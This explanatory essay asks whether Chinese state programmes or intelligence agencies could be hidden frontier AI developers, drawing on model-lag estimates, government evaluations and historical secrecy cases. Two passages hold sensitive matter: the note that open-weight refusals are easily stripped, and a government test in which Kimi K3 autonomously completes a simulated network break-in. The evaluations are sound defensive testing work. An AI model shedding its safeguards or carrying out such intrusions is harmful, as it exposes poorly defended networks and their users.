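# Chinese state programmes and intelligence agencies as AI developers

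## What counts as a state AI developer, and what makes one consequential

A state AI developer is a government body that builds artificial intelligence systems, or funds and directs others who build them, for its own purposes. Most well-known AI developers are private companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. Armies, intelligence agencies and state laboratories also work on AI but publish far less about it. Some observers suspect that the most consequential developers are among these state bodies, particularly in China. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, who thinks it quite possible that China has excellent models it keeps private. This suspicion is hard to test, partly because there is little evidence and partly because "developer" and "consequential" can each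 mean several things.

### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable in the world at the time. Making one takes computing power ("compute" for short), data and skilled staff. The model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with whatever the user types. The weights start as random numbers. During training, thousands of specialised chips run text through the model, compare its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjust the weights to make its predictions slightly better.

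Developers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, though it labels the two American figures speculative. More compute usually produces a better model, but not at a fixed rate. Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 score within a point of each other on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, though Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute. DeepSeek's model came out five months later, and developers who release later can use methods that others have already worked out.

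The first round of training yields a base model, which continues text but follows instructions badly. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions, reason through problems and operate software. Post-training can matter a great deal. Z.ai, a Beijing company, announced in August 2026 that its GLM-5.3 had the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Fine-tuning is similar but smaller in scale, and trains an existing model further for one task, such as sorting radar reports, at a small fraction of the original cost.

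Whoever holds the weights can run the model and modify it. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, so customers send in questions and get answers back. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that most Chinese companies instead make their best models open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that after releasing the weights, the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and that people with the weights can often remove its trained refusals easily.

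Distillation requires no access to a model's weights. A developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which transfers some of the ability without the research that produced it. The technique is standard across the industry, but using it on a rival's model is disputed. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of using it to extract capabilities from American frontier models. Beijing rejected the charge, and an analyst quoted in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* described the allegations as still contested. Researchers at the firm Graphistry suspect that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. This is also unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment for *China's new open-source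 model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

### Four roles for a state

A state can train a model itself. Suppose an army research institute buys 50,000 AI chips, hires two hundred engineers away from industry, gathers the data and runs the training in its own building. The institute decides what the model learns, who tests it and who hears about it. It also has to supply everything a leading company supplies, which makes this by far the most demanding role.

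A ministry might prefer to fund and direct a laboratory. For example, it might pay the bills, choose the director and set a three-year deadline for a model that can plan military logistics, while the staff are civilian researchers, some of whom still publish papers. The ministry's direction matters more than its money in making the laboratory a state developer. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes many kinds of Chinese state support, including an $8.2 billion fund for start-ups, vouchers for subsidised compute, and state-backed laboratories such as Shanghai AI Lab and Zhejiang Lab. A start-up that spends a compute voucher on a shopping chatbot has received a subsidy, but it would be a stretch to call the chatbot a state programme. A laboratory that works to a ministry's goals does run a state programme, though many real institutions fall somewhere between these two cases.

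A state needs far fewer resources to adapt a company's model than to train its own. An intelligence agency could download an open-weight model, copy it to an isolated network (one with no connection to the internet) and fine-tune it on ten years of intercepted messages. A dozen engineers and a few racks of chips might be enough. Outsiders could not inspect the result, but its general ability would still come from the company that trained the original model, which could even be from a rival country. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, downloaded the model's weights from a public website and ran it on its own cloud servers. CAISI only wanted to test the model, but another agency could have used the same weights in its own operations.

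Finally, a government can take control of a company's model. For example, if a private firm built a model that found security holes better than anything on sale, the government could order the firm to hand over the weights, cancel the release and report to the security ministry from then on. The state would then control a frontier model without having trained one. In a much milder intervention in June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted who could use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by putting them under export controls, and the company responded by shutting off access for everyone, Axios reported.

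The headline "Defence ministry has advanced AI" would be true in all four stories. In one, the ministry has a modified copy of a model anyone can download. In another, it has about as many chips and engineers as a large company, and its model might differ from anything the public has seen. So a contract for a chatbot on a military network is good evidence that the military adapts models, but almost no evidence that it trains them. A ministry's role can also change, because one that adapts an open-weight model this year may seize a better model next year.

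### Four senses of "consequential"

In the simplest sense, the most consequential developer is the one with the most capable model, regardless of who uses it or for what purpose.

Danger in use is the risk of deliberate harm, which depends on the model's ability, the intentions of the people who hold it and the safeguards around it. Accidents, by contrast, are unintended. A navy that connects a mediocre model to its air-defence alerts after two weeks of testing may run a greater risk of an accident than a company that has tested a far more capable model for months and connected it to nothing. A developer can also be consequential because its model shifts power between states or within one, for example from citizens and courts to a security service.

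Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows that a model's danger in use can differ greatly from its capability. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American institutes, tested it jointly, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it well behind the leading models. One test gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser. The strongest models turned an average of 20 into attacks that run code of the attacker's choosing, while Kimi K3 managed none. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

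But Kimi K3 finished the whole break-in by itself in one attempt out of ten. The testers concluded that it can autonomously attack small, poorly defended company networks once somebody gives it a foothold and tells it to attack. Their simulation had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real networks would be harder. But an attacker with a hundred possible targets can accept a low success rate, and repeated attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that a full run on the same simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, a somewhat weaker model.

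A model's gap to the frontier can matter even less for power inside a state. A security ministry might want to read its citizens' messages and flag anyone organising a protest. Each message is easy to understand, but there have always been too many to read. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier and recorded a list price of $1.74 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At that price, the ministry could run a billion fifty-token messages through the model for $87,000, not counting the cost of its replies. A person spending ten seconds on each message would need nearly 1,400 working years. The model would make mistakes, including flagging innocent people, but a government willing to tolerate those mistakes could monitor messages on a scale it could not before.

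### The visible field in late 2026

Private companies make the leading AI models that outsiders can see. In late November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models across many tests, with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, and Tom's Hardware (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*) places models from OpenAI, Google and Meta between the two. Such rankings change quickly. The Korea Times reported that Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by September. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are the other Chinese developers with models close to Kimi's level.

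Analysts usually express the gap between two groups of models as a lag in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) computes it by taking an open model's score on its release date and finding when a closed model first scored as high. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how much earlier a closed model reached 51, so it doesn't predict when an open model will reach 60. The main estimates from 2026 are below, the newest from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

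| Source and date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight models against closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro against leading US models, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 against US models, general ability | About 6 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
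| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 against closed models, cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the spread arises because Epoch and AISI compare open-weight models with closed ones, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. The groups overlap heavily but not completely, since Alibaba, for instance, offers some of its Qwen models only through its own servers.

The choice of tests makes a bigger difference. CAISI scores models with a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model gets an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so on a task that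 DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 appeared about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that nobody outside had seen, and on those V4 performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* points out that DeepSeek acknowledges a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, more than its test scores suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models, by almost a factor of two. It cautions that private tests can make open models look worse than they are, because testers often use outside hosting services, which can degrade the models.

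It is less clear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks for open models released between January and September 2025, so its figure of 4 to 7 months in July 2026 shows a narrowing on its tests. Epoch's later estimate of 6 to 7 months is based on different tests, so it cannot show that the gap has widened again. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the gap could reach nine months as Washington tightens the rules on renting American chips abroad and US companies get better at blocking distillation. Bloomberg Intelligence instead sees the gap narrowing. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), it put the best Chinese model only 3 per cent behind on the LiveBench test in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. But the Chinese and US models scored 81.1 and 83.4, so both had already solved most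 of LiveBench, which makes it a poor test for separating strong models.

Most of these estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones, and CAISI's comparison is a reason to favour the upper half of that range for general ability. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently found Chinese models behind, even while commentators kept announcing that China was catching up. All of these figures compare released models, so they exclude any that a company holds back or a ministry has trained for itself.

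## The argument that hidden state programmes could matter most

Nobody has produced good evidence that any ministry owns a better model than the ones in the public rankings. The argument for taking the possibility seriously is a general one about what states want and what they can do:

1. States have a strong motive to own powerful AI and keep it to themselves.
2. They can command the money, staff and chips to build it.
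3. They do not need customers, investors or publicity, which are what make companies visible.
4. They have hidden strategic technology before.
5. So a state programme could matter more than its public record suggests.

Irene Zhang makes a version of this argument about China in *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 ChinaTalk article in which the newsletter's writers guess how Beijing would treat a Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Very little of the argument is specific to China, and people outside the AI field sometimes also suspect the US government of having secret models better than any company's.

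### The motive

Hacking gives a state the clearest reason to keep a model private. If a model found two hundred unknown flaws in the email software that foreign ministries use, an intelligence agency with sole use of the model could break in through any of them until somebody fixed it. If the developer released the model, the software's makers could run it too, find many of the same flaws and fix them. Zhang's colleague Jordan Schneider adds that release brings the Chinese government diffuse benefits, mainly goodwill abroad and trouble for American competitors, but harms a security service that doesn't want everyone else to hack as well as it can.

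The same government also wants economic growth, and a model kept inside a ministry doesn't help the country's factories and software firms. Xi Jinping praised openness at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, although he also called for early warning of AI risks and for keeping AI under human control. That month Moonshot released Kimi K3, apparently without close scrutiny from regulators. Beijing might treat a stronger model differently, but in at least this case the state let a company give away the best model in the country.

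A state may also want a model without wanting to train one, since adapting a downloaded model is much cheaper. Schneider thinks Xi learned from his crackdown on technology companies that the state cannot produce the necessary breakthroughs by itself. If so, a Chinese state that wants secrecy has more reason to control somebody else's model than to build a rival to it.

### Money, staff and chips

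States can order money and people into a project on a scale that no AI company could. Between 1964 and 1980 China spent nearly 40 per cent of its national capital construction budget on the Third Front, a secret military-industrial complex in its interior, according to Kendall and Meyskens's *Introduction* (2024) to a set of papers on the programme. About four million urban workers moved inland for it, and another 11 million people from the countryside worked on its construction sites.

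But it is harder to conscript people to train a frontier model than to dig a railway tunnel. Zhang regards staffing as the weak point of her argument. China has a limited number of leading AI researchers, they know one another, and many have worked or studied abroad. She thinks Beijing is probably wary of bringing some of them into secret work but has little choice. Suppose a ministry needs fifty people with experience of large training runs, and the country has five hundred. If a tenth of the field stopped publishing and left their companies within a year, former colleagues and recruiters would notice. A ministry could avoid this by leaving the researchers at their company and directing its work, but then it would be relying on a developer that outsiders already watch.

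Chips create a similar problem because the supply is limited even for a government that can print money. Any chips that go to a ministry are unavailable to DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. A small secret programme would hardly affect these companies, but one large enough to overtake them all would take a large part of the national supply, and they would have to train less, release models later or find chips elsewhere. Outsiders might notice the slowdown without working out its cause.

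### What makes a company visible

Imagine a company and an intelligence agency finish equally good models on the same day. The company announces its model within hours because it needs customers. It publishes test scores to show that the model beats its rivals, a technical paper to help it hire, and a safety report for regulators and cautious buyers. It tells investors how much it is earning and advertises for more engineers. If the model is open-weight, government testers can publish their own measurements, even if the company dislikes the results.

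The agency copies its model to an isolated network, tests it there, and writes a report that perhaps forty people may read. The public might see a budget total, a contract that describes its purpose vaguely, or an advertisement for data scientists that could describe almost any project. None of these would show whether the model was good. An agency's chief scientist also has no reason to make public predictions like that of Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang, who told Elon Musk on X in June 2026 that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year.

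James Ellis, who worked on codes at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, explained in his memoir why secret researchers don't publish openly (Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*). Most scientists try to publish first because their work gains its value by spreading, but cryptographers gain most when their adversaries know as little as possible. They therefore work in closed communities, large enough for members to check one another's work. GCHQ and the NSA each circulate classified technical journals for this purpose, according to an April 1999 article by the journalist Duncan Campbell (Campbell, in *Going to War over Prime Numbers*). So an absence of public papers from an agency is weak evidence that it has no research.

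But a closed community can be too small. In 1976 one of Ellis's colleagues, Malcolm Williamson, wrote that he had come to doubt the whole theory of the new kind of encryption they had invented. He could not prove it secure, and he wanted help from someone who knew more number theory. A university mathematician could have asked anyone in the world, as Campbell points out, but Williamson could ask only people with the right clearance. A secret AI programme would have the same difficulty. A company with millions of users hears about its model's mistakes every day, including some that its own testers would not have thought to look for. An agency with three hundred users hears about far fewer, and its rivals abroad do not publish papers correcting its errors.

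### What states have hidden before

The historical cases usually cited for state secrecy differ in what the state was hiding, and in how much it took to create.

| Case | What stayed secret | For how long | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ | An idea | 3 to 6 years until outsiders found it, nearly 28 until GCHQ disclosed its own work | Three main inventors |
| Differential cryptanalysis at IBM | An idea that gave its holders a capability | About 16 years until open publication | A design team of ten or more, with consultants |
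| "Two Bombs, One Satellite" | Designs, people and working details | Decades for some researchers, though Washington knew of the bomb project before the first test | Nine years from decision to first nuclear test |
| The Third Front | Facilities, and the plan connecting them | About 14 years in the national press | Roughly 205 billion yuan and 15 million workers |

**Public-key cryptography.** Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to write to each other in code first had to share a secret key. Armies therefore had to produce and distribute enormous quantities of keys. Ellis, like everyone else, assumed this was unavoidable until he read a wartime Bell Telephone report about protecting phone calls. The listener would add noise to the line so that an eavesdropper couldn't understand the call, then subtract the noise, which was easy because the listener alone knew what it was. Ellis realised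 that secret communication needed no shared key if the recipient took part in the encryption.

In January 1970 he proved that written messages could work in the same way. His proof uses three enormous look-up tables, which an eavesdropper may also have. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, x, to the sender. The sender looks up x together with the message in the second table and sends back the result, z. The recipient then looks up z together with k in the third table, which gives the message. The eavesdropper has seen x and z but not k, and cannot work backwards to find k if the tables are big and random enough.

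Such tables would be impossibly large, but in November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, replaced them with arithmetic. The recipient chooses two prime numbers, say 5 and 7, and sends out their product, 35. To send the message 2, the sender calculates 2³⁵, divides it by 35 and transmits the remainder, 18. The recipient uses the two primes to work out two powers that undo the encryption, here the fifth and the third. 18⁵ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and 18³ leaves 2 when divided by 5. The only number below 35 that leaves 2 both times is 2 itself. Anyone can split 35 into 5 and 7, but when the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to split their product on an ordinary computer.

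Williamson contributed two further methods, in internal papers of January 1974 and August 1976. The later method lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. Researchers outside GCHQ soon rediscovered and published these ideas. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman put forward the general idea in June 1976 and a method essentially identical to Williamson's that November. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published a close relative of Cocks's scheme in April 1977. GCHQ had been about six years ahead on the idea and a little over three years ahead on the first practical system, but it did not disclose its work until December 1997.

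Historians had some doubts about the disclosure at first, because GCHQ had released only retyped copies of a few selected papers. GCHQ later put scans of two originals online, and they match the retyped versions apart from formatting and small slips. Diffie accepted the British claim, and so does *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a tribute to him from the US Department of Defense. Former NSA director Bobby Inman claimed in a speech that the agency had also found public-key methods in the early 1970s. Nobody has verified this, and Campbell suspects that Inman had heard about the British work and misunderstood.

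GCHQ kept public-key cryptography secret for several years but did almost nothing with it. One of the leading American designers of equipment for checking arms control treaties first learned of the idea from *Scientific American* and started work at once. By 1986 the public version was running inside monitoring boxes around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Judged by capability alone, GCHQ was the most consequential developer of public-key cryptography for several years, but by almost any other measure Diffie, Hellman and the team at MIT were.

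**Differential cryptanalysis.** The American case lasted longer and had more practical effect. In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. DES scrambles a 64-bit block in sixteen rounds, mixing in parts of a secret key each time. An attacker who doesn't know the key soon loses track of a single message. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker follows two messages and looks only at the difference between them. Each round mixes the same key bits into both messages, so the key cancels out of the difference at that step.

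The attacker can then exploit patterns in how differences pass through the cipher. In one component of DES, a certain input difference produces one particular output difference in eight cases out of 32, whereas an even spread would give two. The attacker can use such imbalances to deduce the key by encrypting a vast number of chosen pairs.

IBM's team knew all this by 1974, according to team member Coppersmith's *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). The designers chose the cipher's components to keep the imbalances small, so that breaking it this way takes more than a thousand terabytes of chosen text. IBM published the complete cipher but, after discussions with the NSA, withheld the reasons for its design because they would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. Many outsiders took the silence as a sign that DES had a hidden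 weakness, although the withheld reasons would have shown that it was designed to resist this attack.

Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, while attacking a different cipher, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir soon applied it to DES. They write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that IBM's team had to keep the technique secret for 18 years, until the team first admitted knowing it shortly before the book went to the publishers. This is a better precedent for the argument than GCHQ's, because a small group was well over a decade ahead of the public in a field that academics were studying, and it used what it knew in a product that banks relied on.

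**Two Bombs, One Satellite** is the Chinese name for the programme that gave the country nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. The leadership decided to build an atomic bomb in 1955 and tested one on 16 October 1964, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *China Builds the Bomb*, a history by John Lewis and Xue Litai. In between, China, then a poor country, had to find, mine and process uranium as well as design the weapon. The programme was highly secret in its early years, and Zhang notes that some of its researchers could not talk about their experiences until decades later.

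China's nuclear programme was much less of a secret from Washington, which knew about the project but not its details. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) explains that American intelligence followed the work for several years, although with inadequate sources. In early 1964 Lyndon Johnson's advisers were debating whether to bomb the programme's facilities, and the CIA was planning covert action against the test site at Lop Nor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. When China carried out the test, the White House's *Statement by the President on Chinese Communist Detonation of Nuclear Devices* (1964) called it "no surprise".

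In 1964 the Chinese general staff warned that most of the country's industry was in fourteen large coastal cities, exposed to air raids and nuclear attack. Mao responded by ordering a second industrial base inland, known as the Third Front. Planners dispersed and hid its key factories near mountains, sometimes in caves. Nearly 400 state enterprises moved inland from the coast, according to Meyskens's *Mao's Third Front* (2020).

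Estimates of the Third Front's cost differ by a factor of ten. Meyskens gives 20.5 billion yuan for capital construction, while the encyclopedia entry *Third Front (China)* gives 205 billion. The larger figure is more plausible, because the historian Barry Naughton remembers reading a Chinese economist's complaint that the country had wasted 100 billion yuan on the Third Front, about five times the smaller figure.

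The programme's name first appeared in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, in January 1978, in a passing mention in a story about a man who had fought a factory fire. Yet Naughton writes in *The "Third Front" after Sixty Years* (2024) that nearly everybody in China at the time knew the general story because they had some experience of it. Meyskens gives more weight to ignorance, and to people pretending not to know. Both accounts could be true if workers knew about their own factory and the programme's broad purpose but not its name or full extent. In 1982 Naughton copied every concrete reference he found in a Wuhan library onto index cards, and about a hundred cards were enough for the first serious article on the entire programme.

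Foreign intelligence agencies could see many Chinese factories from the air. *Chinese Industry from the Air* (Tomlinson 1967), an article that the CIA kept secret until 1994, describes how analysts used photographs from U-2 spy planes to follow a plant's construction from the clearing of the ground to the last building. They could also estimate an aluminium works' yearly output by assuming one ton per square yard of the halls where the metal was made. But they couldn't identify some industries from photographs. Two of the leading American titanium producers worked in old steel mills whose outsides had not changed, so an analyst would have mistaken them for steel mills.

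Most of the Third Front's factories never became important. Naughton concludes that they provided no concrete military benefit and that many produced nothing, but Meyskens estimates that half the projects were economically viable, according to a review of his book (Lüthi (2020), in *Mao's Secret Factories in Cold War China*). Even on his estimate, the programme produced much less than its effort would suggest, though it involved fifteen million people and over a decade of secrecy.

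All of these cases are known because somebody eventually disclosed them, so the list omits any secret that a state has kept completely. The cases show that long concealment is possible, but not how often states attempt it or how often it succeeds.

### Is a model easier to hide than a factory?

Zhang thinks that in many ways it is. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much AI compute China has. Satellite photographs of a data centre do not show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used. So many Chinese companies are training and running models that a secret project could look like another commercial one. The titanium problem applies here too. If a ministry rents a quarter of a commercial data centre through a front company, the building looks the same from above and uses about the same electricity as it would with ordinary customers.

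However, poor estimates hide small programmes much better than large ones. Suppose outsiders believe that China has between one and two million advanced chips. That estimate is too imprecise to reveal a ministry with 50,000 of them. But a ministry with 800,000 would hold between two-fifths and four-fifths of the country's supply, leaving well-known companies visibly short. The further a hidden model is meant to surpass public ones, the more chips its makers would probably need. Buildings have also become harder to hide since Mao's time. In 2026, satellite pictures showed new activity linked to China's nuclear programme in parts of Sichuan that had belonged to the Third Front, according to Business Standard.

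Sceptics also reply that governments no longer lead in high technology. In 1960 or 1970 the American armed forces got almost everything first. In cryptography the NSA had the most money, the first choice of mathematicians, a long head start and an arrangement that often let it hear about outside inventions first. It has no comparable advantage in AI, where companies made the main advances and hired most of the people who know how to repeat them. A government trying to catch up in secret would have to spend enormous sums, build giant data centres and recruit well-known researchers without anyone noticing. The sceptics accept that agencies may have specialised military models, or versions of company models with fewer restrictions, but argue that using a company's model does not put an agency ahead of the company.

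This reply is more convincing about the United States than about China. The leading companies are American, their staff move between firms and talk to journalists, and Congress has to approve the funding for a secret programme. China's government has more control over what its companies and researchers say, and publishes less about its budget. But China's best visible models trail the American ones by some months. A secret Chinese programme would have to close that gap and also overtake China's own companies, with fewer people than those companies have in total.

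### An idea or an industrial project

Frontier models depend partly on ideas, and a small team could keep an idea secret for a while. A method that halves the compute needed for training might fit on a page, as Cocks's encryption scheme did. But Cocks could check his method on paper, whereas a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the only way to find out is to test it, which takes chips. Outsiders would also be more likely to find the same method. GCHQ kept its lead when very few people outside the agencies were working on codes, but thousands of researchers in rival companies are now looking for better ways to train models. DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly matched Grok 4 with a small fraction of the compute, which suggests that useful methods do not stay exclusive for long.

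Training a frontier model, like making aluminium, needs expensive equipment, a great deal of electricity and a large skilled workforce, all at the same time. In this it resembles the bomb project and the Third Front, where China kept the details secret but foreign intelligence learned about the project or could photograph the plants. These cases make it less likely that a state programme training its own frontier model from scratch could be both far ahead of everyone else and completely unknown.

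Once training is finished, Zhang is right that a model is easier to hide than a mine. A factory has to stay where it is for as long as it makes anything, but a model's weights are a file. A security service can copy them onto a few disks, carry them into an ordinary office building and run them on a modest number of chips. The model is about as easy to hide whether the service trained it, adapted one that it downloaded or took one from a company.

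The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than its supporters sometimes draw. A state could well be using AI in ways that matter more than anything in its public record, such as searching for flaws in foreign software or reading its citizens' messages, and neither requires the best model in the world. For a state to have secretly trained the best model, much more would have to be true at once, including that it had obtained enough chips and had hired enough researchers without their previous employers noticing they were gone.

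## China's state plans and state laboratories

China's government publishes long plans for AI, and an openly declared project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would appear in them. AGI usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ. Analysts who have read the same plans disagree about whether they contain such a project. Johnson (2025) argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* that AGI has grown from a research aim in 2017 into an explicit policy goal. RAND associates the "race to AGI" with Washington and finds that officials in Beijing mostly discuss economic and industrial uses.

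The argument in this section relies mainly on five texts. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued two of them. The Politburo is the group of about two dozen leaders at the top of the Communist Party, and Xi Jinping uses its study sessions to set priorities.

| Text | What it asks for | General AI in the text |
|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan, State Council, July 2017 | A world-leading AI industry by 2030 | Appears among the research topics, as mathematics and theory |
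| Xi to the Politburo, October 2018 | Breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools | Not by name |
| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | Chips and software under Chinese control, and wide adoption | Not in the passages Johnson quotes |
| "AI+" opinions, State Council, August 2025 | AI throughout science, industry and public administration | Not in the passages Johnson quotes |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Computing networks, AI chips and "AI+" until 2030 | A clause on exploring paths towards it, and an item under brain science |

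### Translating "general AI"

The dispute starts with the phrase 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means something like "for general use", so translators can write either "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "general-purpose AI". A chatbot that can draft a contract and translate a recipe is already general-purpose AI, but few people would call it AGI for that reason alone.

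CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, translated the phrase as "general-purpose AI" in one of its translations. Its translator explains that Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human thought. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology policy, reads the phrase similarly in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the newest five-year plan.

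Official usage gives this reading some support. In June 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told its units to plan for both general large models and models for particular industries. The Chinese terms are *tongyong* (general-use) and *zhuanyong* (special-use), and a general-use model in this sense is one that wasn't built specifically for an industry such as steelmaking or health care. Johnson takes the ministry's instructions as a sign that AGI had entered national industrial strategy, but "general large models" also describes products that Chinese companies were already selling.

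"General AI" must sometimes mean more than what DeepSeek and Alibaba already offer, because the government's 2026 plan calls for exploring pathways towards it. Beijing's city government used similar words in 2023, when it called for new paths through robots and brain-inspired systems. In both cases officials seem to want a more capable AI than the one they have, though not necessarily one that equals a person.

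Researchers at CSET have used both senses of AGI. In a 2023 study of Chinese papers, William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and two colleagues describe China's aim as broadly capable AI, also called AGI. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) define AGI as intelligence that matches or exceeds human skill at most cognitive operations, and write that China's government shares the goal of building it. Evidence that Beijing wants broadly capable AI doesn't show that it also wants AI that matches the human mind.

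### Which passages support which reading

In Johnson's translation, the 2017 plan's research topics include "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", and the Chinese contains the disputed phrase. Later in the same article, Johnson writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the phrase, which his own quotation contradicts. According to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), the 2026 plan is the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That can be right only if the 2017 wording means something else or the 2017 plan was not consequential. Under either translation, the quoted passage covers mathematics and theory and does not describe a system to build.

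In an October 2018 speech, Xi called AI a strategic lever in global technological competition and urged scientists to venture into its uncharted zones. Johnson acknowledges that Xi did not use the term AGI, but thinks the speech presupposed the idea. However, Chinese leaders use similar language about much more ordinary technologies. The 2026 plan, for example, calls for decisive breakthroughs in machine tools and advanced materials.

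In April 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 model had persuaded many observers that a Chinese company could compete near the frontier, Xi told the Politburo to seize the opportunity and develop AI hardware and software that China controlled. He also asked for an innovation system led by companies, in a passage that Johnson puts in a footnote. Xi could still intend the state to direct the companies' work, but this request makes it less likely that he was planning a state laboratory to overtake them.

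The "AI+" opinions of August 2025 are weak evidence for Johnson's view that AGI entered long-term national planning at that point. The passages he quotes are about AI agents, scientific models, companies organised around AI and cooperation between people and machines in public administration. He links these to AGI by calling them "AGI-adjacent" or "applied AGI". The opinions also set adoption targets of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, which officials could meet with ordinary chatbots and agents.

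The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) is better evidence. The economist Martin Chorzempa told DigiChina that it mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan. The clause on exploring pathways towards general AI comes at the end of a sentence about AI agents, robots and other technologies. A LessWrong post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, complains that the planners gave only part of one sentence of a 140-page document to what its author regards as humanity's greatest invention.

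A clause's importance depends on what five-year plans do. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argues that provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on the plan's priorities, so the clause will commit resources in a way that the 2017 document did not. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society told DigiChina that the plans are now high-level guidance, with flexibility about how to reach the goals. Costigan adds that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, does not mention AGI, and she concludes that Beijing sees AGI as a worthwhile but longer-term pursuit.

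Costigan also regards the clause as the closest the plan comes to AGI, but a list of frontier projects elsewhere in the plan arguably comes closer. Its entry on brain science ends with "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", and "build" is a firmer word than "explore". The entry on AI in the same list includes chips, software, better algorithms and data security, but not general AI. The plan's firmest commitment to anything like AGI is therefore in brain research rather than in the large language models that the leading companies rely on.

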